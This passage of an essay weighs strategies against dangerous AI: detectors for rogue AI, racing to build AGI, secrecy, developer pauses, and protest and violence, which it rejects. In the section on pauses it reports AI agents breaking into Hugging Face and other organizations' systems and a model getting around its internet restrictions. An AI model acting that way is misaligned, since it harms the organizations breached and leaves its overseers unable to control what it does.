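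The engineer thought such a network could be fairly hard to hack but might still fail. Neither the engineer nor the person who had raised the question was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behavior. A crude detector that reacts quickly would shut down ordinary computers, and one that reacts slowly would miss a careful AI. A precise detector would need either frequent updates, which give attackers a way in, or the ability to recognize new kinds of AI without them. Even high accuracy might not be enough. If the network checked ten million computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise ten false alarms a day.

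The engineer also believed that non-nuclear pulse devices still depend on explosives, so firing one by mistake would be more like launching a missile than flipping a switch. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia and the device belonged to the United States, a false alarm could start a war. Wide participation would help if each country controlled the devices on its own territory and had agreed in advance on who reviews the alerts, but it would not make the detector more accurate.

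These difficulties also affect unilateral plans, because a company that wanted to stop every dangerous project would have to find them all first. Yudkowsky's questions do not show that one developer could do the job better than an immune system, though Critch's example leaves open whether an immune system would work.

### Acts, processes and agreements in advance

One defender of pivotal acts was happy to consider pivotal processes but objected to ruling out acts. This person expected something fairly local and sudden to be necessary, and worried that mistakes would be harder to spot in plans with many steps and participants. Committees might also delay a careful project until a careless one overtook it. If respectable people refused to discuss pivotal acts, a company that ended up needing one would have to improvise at the last minute. Critch's evidence about fear and distrust concerns organizations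 that adopt such a plan, so it gives little reason to stop researchers from studying one openly.

The defender also found two meanings in Critch's claim that a process is "safer". The process might be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it might make disaster from any cause less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to use the defender's example, the FDA kept laboratories from using unauthorized coronavirus tests. This reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but in the defender's view the resulting lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a slow international process might never hurt anybody and still allow a reckless company to finish first. Critch argues mainly that a process causes less harm itself. To show that it makes catastrophe less likely, he would also need to show that it could finish in time.

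A reader who favored gradual change replied that thinking in terms of pivotal acts leads people to overlook small improvements that add up. The reader's example was a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it worked, and each year persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers, about a third would still be unconvinced after five years. That would be excellent progress if danger rises with the number of careless developers, but not nearly enough if any one of them could destroy the world. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly and widely dangerous AI would spread, as well as about who should respond to it.

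An unusual suggestion in the discussion of *Pivotal act intentions* combines the two approaches. AI developers would sign a contract before anyone had AGI. Once one succeeded, the others would stop their own attempts if the winner or its AI asked, and the winner would promise to treat them well in return. Shutting down a signatory would not be unilateral, because it would have agreed to the procedure. Second place would also be worth more, which in Tan's model reduces the pressure to deploy first.

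The contract's signatories would need ways to check that the winner's system was safe and to hold an overwhelmingly powerful winner to its promise. Their governments would probably want a say too. Under the contract, someone would need to use force only against developers who refused to sign. If one of those developers was a government with nuclear weapons, neither a lone company nor a coalition could safely stop it.

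## Building advanced AI first, or in secret

A group that fears AGI can try to build it before its rivals do. This requires neither a contract with them nor an attack on them, and investors will fund it.

### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman argued for building advanced AI first in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

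This whole argument depends on the claim that nobody can stop AI, and Altman gave no reason for it. He expected governments to act, since he promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. A month later, though, he proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way, and Musk agreed. In their emails from that year, the founders did not discuss whether they could have used the same money and famous names in a serious attempt to prevent a race to build AI.

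OpenAI's founders worried about safety and about who would hold the power, but they planned to deal with both themselves. In Altman's plan of June 2015, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he added that nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. By 2017 the founders were arguing about which of them might end up in control of AGI.

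On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff "massive counteroffers", and the founding team soon got raises of $100,000 each. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he asked for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Within three months of its launch, a project meant to make AGI safer was bidding up salaries and setting deadlines, though this doesn't prove that it made AGI more dangerous.

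### How each entrant encourages the next

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the company's position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The company has also argued that researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make such models safe. Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

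Altman's 2015 claim that nobody could stop AI was a guess. Each new AI company has made it more likely to be right, because each gives investors something else to fund and governments another powerful firm to restrain. Yet each founder can truthfully say that AGI would probably come without them. If every founder decides alone, the one who most overestimates the value of starting a company will start one, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

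Suppose, for illustration, that AGI from the existing developers would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AGI from a careful newcomer a 20 percent chance. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of finishing first and changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 30 percent to 27.5. If its arrival makes every developer hurry, adding three points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 30.5. The newcomer helps only if the faster race adds less risk than the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage, which in this example is a quarter of 10 points, or 2.5. Founders know their own intentions much better than they know how competitors will react, so they are likely to see the benefit more clearly than the harm.

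A careful company may also do good without finishing first, because others may copy its methods, as OpenAI promised to copy Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. The illustration leaves out this influence, which may be the best reason for a careful group to enter the race. But a company that must keep up with its rivals will find some safety measures too expensive to adopt, so it can't set an example with them.

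Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for existing, since a pause that let a less careful developer take the lead might make everyone less safe. But companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, and every strong competitor that enters makes the race closer, even if it is careful.

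### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a version of the argument that applies to countries, usually the United States and China. Its supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country that would probably win.

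They describe the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. They then revise two of the payoffs.

| What countries A and B do | A's payoff, as supporters of racing see it | A's payoff, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
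| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

They reduce the payoff for a mutual race because hurrying makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and alignment would prevent only one of them. Whoever controlled an aligned AGI could still misuse it. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions might wear down a society until it collapsed, or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. A developer's care about alignment does little to protect against these dangers.

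Hurrying also undermines the research that is supposed to make a race safe. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer in too much of a hurry to stop if it is. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

A country has less to gain from racing alone because winning may not let it dominate its rivals. It might need to be many steps ahead to do that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no AI company can currently stop a determined state from stealing its models. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centers.

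Even with the revised payoffs, racing is never the worse choice for a country that can't affect what its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both bring 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint brings 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the payoffs give a rough idea of how large that effect would need to be. Holding back is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60. With the original payoffs, the chance would have to fall from 90 percent to below about 27.

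The strongest reply to the case against racing is that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain of this, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They are probably right that the United States can't be certain about China, since it can influence China in many ways. The reply is more convincing from a small company, since Google would hardly have stopped working on AI in 2015 if Altman had stayed out.

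But the order of the payoffs may be wrong for people who expect AGI to kill everyone. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If that makes a mutual race the worst outcome, racing is never the better choice. The people most afraid of AGI then have the least reason to race, unless they trust their own AGI far more than anybody else's. Founders of careful companies usually have that trust, and in Tan's model such confidence made a player deploy sooner.

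### Spending a lead on safety

China may not be racing to build superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little in its public statements or behavior to suggest that it is. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, which is odd for a country in a desperate race. Their evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese program, which would leave fewer public signs. They fear that American talk of a race could push China into one, which could end in a Chinese win, a war, or AI that nobody controls.

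Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI was instead a reason for the United States to compete fiercely. He thought a "healthy lead" would give it time for extra alignment work at the critical moment and let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then want to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. These are good reasons to doubt the plan would work, but Aschenbrenner is still right that a developer with no lead has little room to slow down.

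They also suggest an easier way to help. No country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A careful group could likewise share its safety research without trying to build advanced AI first, provided it could do useful research on models that other people had built.

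### Keeping results secret

Sharing research can also do harm if it helps other people build AGI faster. Partly for this reason, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's work would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's difficulty was that nobody could tell in advance which insights into alignment would also speed up AI. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and lower bound for each result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to inventing the systems that can. An insight into alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find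 out which.

Some of MIRI's other reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. MIRI found that its researchers thought more freely in private, when they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with other people on the same problems, which it considered a real drawback.

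MIRI also recognized that this fear matters less if AGI is close, because its ideas would have little time to influence anyone else's systems. People who have given up on governments because they expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to keep theoretical research secret.

Yudkowsky and Soares later judged that their alignment research had failed. When MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2024, it had to persuade the kind of people it had stopped trying to explain itself to. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since researchers who published everything hadn't solved alignment either. But outsiders can't check the unpublished work for mistakes or missed opportunities, or judge whether any of it was dangerous enough to hide.

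OpenAI became more secretive too. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who warned that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that openness could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware, if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI, though sharing would help with recruitment in the meantime. The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had built the model. It cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted.

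Sutskever went further at Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. The plan would free the company from the pressure to release a new model every few months, but the public and most officials would first encounter its technology at its most dangerous, without having seen weaker versions go wrong. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, but now thought it more important to release AI gradually, and that the company might change its plan.

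Secrecy also makes rivals suspicious. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) lists signs that a competitor has begun a crash program, including that its top researchers have stopped publishing. A group that stops publishing to avoid speeding up AI looks the same from the outside as one that is trying to win.

A developer can keep its training methods secret and still show regulators what its systems can do and report when they misbehave. MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing some findings only with chosen groups. If a company also hides its progress and its accidents, governments lose the warning they need to act, and the company's belief that governments will fail becomes harder to test.

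### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project was a poor model for Altman to choose, because it is Belfield's main example of a race that wasn't happening. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. Then German scientists split the uranium atom. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to call for an American program. The project that followed took as much as 0.4 percent of the country's output in its peak year.

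The Germans considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't rule out that the reaction would set fire to the atmosphere. The Germans had already dropped out when the Americans achieved their first chain reaction that December.

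Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, he explains that he never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against the Germans. He had doubts once he saw how long the Americans were taking, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb long before, he resigned.

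He was the only scientist who did. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others with the same motive stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he pretended to be worried about his wife in Poland.

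Belfield concludes that secrecy helps keep a mistaken race going. One of his readers replied that the other scientists at Los Alamos already had the information that convinced Rotblat, which suggests that people who have given years to a project find it hard to stop even when they know the facts. Secrecy also worked poorly against the remaining rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies learned so much from the project that the country tested its own bomb four years after the war.

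The scientists also lost control of what they had built. They had joined so that the right side would have the bomb first, and it did, but other people decided what to do with it. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In July 1945 seventy scientists signed Szilard's petition to restrict the bomb's use, but the secretary of state kept it from reaching President Truman. Many of the scientists organized to campaign for international control of nuclear energy only after the bombings, according to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*.

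Several readers thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Another reader objected that he had picked two races that rested on mistakes, the bomb project and the American missile buildup of the late 1950s. The air force and the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1961, but it had four and the United States had about forty. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as when American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take ten years. Belfield replied that he was offering a warning, not measuring how often such mistakes happen.

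The case supports checking whether a rival is racing, and deciding in advance what evidence would be a reason to stop. It is a better warning for American officials who worry about China than for the founders of OpenAI, whose rival really was working on general AI. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

### Holding back while rivals continue

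In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies stopped some of their work while their rivals carried on, whereas Los Alamos had kept working after its rival quit. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a system learns from rewards for good results). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations' systems during faulty tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more broadly in September, after a model got around its internet restrictions. It set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

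These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Each company paused without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals to stop. OpenAI also gave up a planned release, which probably cost it money. Anthropic stopped some training in the middle of a close race, even though six months earlier it had made its policy on pausing depend on its lead.

But the companies were responding to failures that had already embarrassed them and exposed them to lawsuits and regulation, so they had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose system seemed to be behaving well would have fewer such reasons. The summer's pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released a new model two days after the September incident at OpenAI.

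These pauses also used up little of a developer's lead. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need six months to catch up, and two weeks is about a thirteenth of that. American rivals are closer. A developer that found it needed two more years to make its system safe would have to let all these rivals overtake it or persuade them to wait too.

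## Drastic advocacy: protest, lawbreaking and violence

People who can't build AGI and can't persuade the companies to wait may still try to force them to. Drastic advocacy needs no chips or investors, and one person can begin it immediately. Its defenders, like those of other unilateral action, start from the claim that governments will not act in time. Its methods range from fasting to attempted murder, and the more a method imposes on other people, the more its users have to prove beyond the failure of governments.

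### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI might end humanity, and call for AI development to stop. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that he gave up after 30 days without a response because his "body was beginning to shut down".

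Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London that month. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after a little over two. Trazzi asked the head of DeepMind to say publicly that it would halt work on its most advanced models if every other major AI company agreed to do the same. DeepMind would have given up little by agreeing, because it would not have had to stop alone. The request also made sense if companies keep racing mainly because each expects the others to. DeepMind made no such promise during the strike.

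A hunger strike needs the least justification because it imposes very little on anyone else. The striker must show only that ordinary persuasion has failed and that a fast has some chance of doing better. But a fast works only if it shames its target or wins over people who are watching, and neither fast produced a visible concession. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a year later, Amodei called for slower progress, though this fell far short of Reichstadter's demand. AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, which is a likelier cause of his call than a fast the previous autumn.

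### Blockades and the necessity defense

Stop AI wants a permanent, worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. According to Stop AI's notice for an early trial date, its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI on September 12, 2024, and the entrance to another OpenAI building on September 24 and October 21. On February 22, 2025, they chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

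A blockade imposes more on other people than a hunger strike does, though still not much. Employees lose part of a day, and someone might need to leave the building in an emergency. The protesters have to explain what they gain by blocking the door instead of standing beside it. A blockade has to work by attracting attention, troubling the employees, or getting the protesters' argument into court. The protesters can't claim to have delayed AGI, because a company's models keep training while its front door is shut.

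Members of Stop AI planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. The group said their actions were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman, hoping to use his evidence about the danger, but a court quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

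Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn, but the jury convicted her in 2026 on all four counts: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed the interference count over concerns about free speech. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, starting on August 14. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines and fees.

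The argument from necessity seems to have failed before a jury. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) that the jury was not persuaded that fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law. That verdict doesn't bind any other court, but activists in other movements have also struggled with the necessity defense. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that a California appeals court rejected it for an animal-rights trespasser in April 2026.

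CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* also describes the sidewalk offer. The offer is awkward for Stop AI because its members could have said everything they wanted to the same employees from a few feet away, without breaking the law. Their best answer is that nobody reports on people standing on a sidewalk, whereas the arrests led to a trial, a famous witness and coverage in Israel. That is true, but the attention was limited. About 20 members came to the group's press conference at the start of the trial, and Gazetteer SF says it was the only news outlet that attended in response to the press release.

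Kaufmyn has since focused on the city government. She told Gazetteer SF that the group was already demonstrating outside City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This change is sensible, but it fits poorly with the idea that people must break the law because institutions are hopeless. Many people who block doors are trying to make a government act. Their justification only requires that governments are slow or inattentive, which is much easier to show than that governments cannot act at all.

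### Leaks and damage to property

An employee who publishes a company's secrets can claim to be repairing an institution instead of bypassing it, because the public and its representatives can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Daniel Ellsberg could make this argument about the Pentagon Papers, which he leaked in 1971. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without being punished, which shows that some of them thought the authorized ways to raise concerns were too limited.

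Those routes have since improved a little, because California's new law on large AI developers protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A leaker now has to explain why telling the authorities would not be enough. The leaker also has to be sure that the material will inform people without helping anyone build something dangerous. A company's concealed test results would probably meet both conditions, but its training methods would probably fail the second, since every rival could use them.

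Damaging a company's property gives the public no new information, so anyone who justifies it by institutional failure has to argue that it delays AI development or costs the company enough to make it change course. The first claim is weak because the leading company's rivals are close behind. Suppose the leader is one month ahead and sabotage delays it by three months. Its nearest rival catches up after one month and carries on, so AGI arrives at most one month later, and the new leader may be less careful. A halt in one country would not last either, so a saboteur would have to slow every leading developer in several countries, repeatedly, without killing anybody or provoking a crackdown on peaceful critics.

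Using sabotage to raise AI companies' costs is no more promising. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and equipment. A million dollars of damage would be about one part in 725,000 of that, and insurers and taxpayers would pay for some of the repairs and policing. Sabotage can succeed against a business with thin profits that can't find new investors. AI companies are in the opposite position, and an attack would give them a good reason to ask governments for protection.

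### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Officers arrested him there.

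State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). He also faces state charges of attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, and the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

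The evidence about his motive comes mostly from his own writing. Thubron, in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports that police found a document on him that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and included a part about "our impending extinction". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay he had published online, "A Eulogy for Man", which blames "a few insecure men at the top" for the race to build AI and then praises a "warrior" who will kill for his ideas in the belief that the world will benefit. He seems to have reasoned that because a few people had made the choice for everyone, somebody had to fight them.

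His lawyer, however, said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI. She called the case a property crime at best and accused prosecutors of exaggerating it to please a billionaire. An FBI official said the attack was planned and targeted. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person in a mental health crisis can still make plans, and their delusions can draw on a real public debate.

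PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama was not one of its activists. It said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had taken no other part in the organization. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also argued that people with legitimate fears need peaceful ways to act on them, or more of them will act alone with nobody to support or restrain them. This argument is plausible, though it is partly a case for PauseAI's own existence. The moderators had no way to find out what Moreno-Gama meant to do.

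In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. On July 8, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) that the man had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyer was not requesting this at the time. The charges are allegations until proven in court.

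Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car apparently fired a gun at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but Thubron reports no connection with fear of AI, so it would be a mistake to count the shooting as a second attack by an opponent of AI.

A few months earlier, in late 2025, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Nobody in the group had seen him since when Kaufmyn's trial began, and she used her press conference to plead with him to get in touch. The warning doesn't prove that he intended to hurt anyone, but members of a group committed to nonviolence can't be certain that everyone who shares their fears will remain nonviolent.

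### Yudkowsky on force by states

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, calls for force by governments, though his critics often cite it simply as a call for violence. Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

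In an addendum, he explained why he had been so blunt. He argued that every law ultimately depends on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty nobody will enforce achieves nothing. He thought a writer who recommends a policy should state its downsides openly. He later gave the same reason for using "burn all GPUs" as his example of a pivotal act.

A government enforcing a treaty differs from a man with a firebomb in three relevant ways. It can announce the rule beforehand, so that anyone who obeys it is safe. Officials who order a strike are accountable, at least in a democracy. And governments acting together could cut off the supply of chips and monitor the large data centers, whereas a private attacker can only hurt a few people or delay one company.

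Enforcement by states can also lack the consent of the people it affects. An airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty would still be unilateral, and it could kill far more people than any individual attacker has. Yudkowsky can consistently defend enforcement by states and reject violence by individuals, but not on the ground that only individuals impose decisions on people who had no say.

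### Does predicting doom license violence?

Critics of the most pessimistic writers object more generally that if AI will almost certainly kill everyone and governments will not stop it, almost anything that might help seems permissible, including murder. Readers who take the prediction seriously may draw that conclusion even if its author never does. David Krueger, an AI researcher who urges people to take nonviolent action, said outside Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". People are generally allowed to use force against someone holding a gun to their head, so a listener could easily take the comparison further than Krueger does.

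Yudkowsky considered both parts of this worry in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a bleak essay from April 2022. One imagined questioner wants to act as if a clever scheme will work, because everybody is dead anyway if it doesn't. He tells the questioner not to, because this means abandoning the real situation for an imaginary one in which the scheme makes sense. Another asks whether speaking so plainly is wise when it may drive fools to desperation. He replies that he had spent years trying not to panic people, and that hadn't worked either.

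The usual reply to the critics is that violence would not stop AI and would discredit the people who want to stop it. In the nearly hopeless case of the earlier survival model, institutions have a 1 percent chance of acting in time, and humanity has a 2 percent chance of surviving if they don't. Even if an attack had one chance in 10,000 of preventing the catastrophe, which is generous, and no chance of causing it, the attack would lower the overall chance of survival if it cut the institutions' chance from 1 percent to below about 0.99 percent. An attack that let companies portray their critics as dangerous could easily do that much damage. The reply therefore gives even someone close to despair, who cares only about survival, a reason to refrain from violence.

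But the reply depends on facts, which a person in despair may get wrong. Someone who believes that institutions are certain to fail will think violence can't hurt their chances. Someone else may believe that one particular death would change everything. A rule against killing is more reliable than a calculation about AI policy, because it doesn't require an angry or frightened person to estimate probabilities well. Writers who predict doom therefore need to reject violence on moral as well as practical grounds, because a reader who is told only that violence wouldn't work may look for a kind that would.

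Even so, the critics are wrong to treat a prediction of catastrophe as a license for violence. An argument for an attack also needs the premises that killing people would help and that it is allowed, and someone who only predicts catastrophe has asserted neither. A crime by someone who believes the prediction doesn't make the prediction less likely to be true. The same fear also leads far more people to write to legislators, which crime reports don't record.

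The AI companies have spread the prediction too. Kaufmyn explained her blockade partly by citing Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". After the attack, Altman asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric and also wrote that fear of AI was justified. If public warnings of extinction make violence more likely, the executives who gave those warnings while raising money to build the technology bear some of the responsibility.

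### What experiments on protest have found

Researchers have tested whether drastic advocacy discredits a cause, using causes other than AI risk. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people learned about either moderate or extreme protests. The extreme ones were harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protesters used extreme methods. In five, they also viewed the cause itself less favorably, largely regardless of their earlier politics. They tended to see the extreme acts as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters.

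Two of the same researchers found an apparent benefit in a later study. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but people supported the group more when a radical group in the same movement used methods such as property destruction or violence. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison, and people identified with them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

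The two studies are compatible, because extreme methods can reduce support for the group that uses them while making a more moderate group look better. Stop AI's blockades might therefore make it less popular but help PauseAI. But the public would have to know that the two groups are separate. People have had decades to learn that there are different kinds of environmentalists, while most have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. After the firebombing, The Decoder initially said the suspect was probably a follower of PauseAI, and the group had to explain that he wasn't one of its activists. If the public confuses a moderate group with the attacker, that group loses support, as the movements in the 2020 experiments did.

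Both studies also measured what people said soon after reading about a group. Neither shows whether an attack changes a law, or how the effect changes after weeks of news coverage and a criminal trial. A government may respond to an attack on an executive by watching peaceful activists more closely, even if some people have come to like those activists more.

### Could a mass movement stop AI?

The best-known historical evidence for nonviolence is Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which they expanded into a book in 2011. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns attracted about 200,000 people on average, compared with 50,000 for violent ones, partly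 because joining them took less courage and physical strength. Large, peaceful crowds were also more likely to persuade soldiers and officials to change sides.

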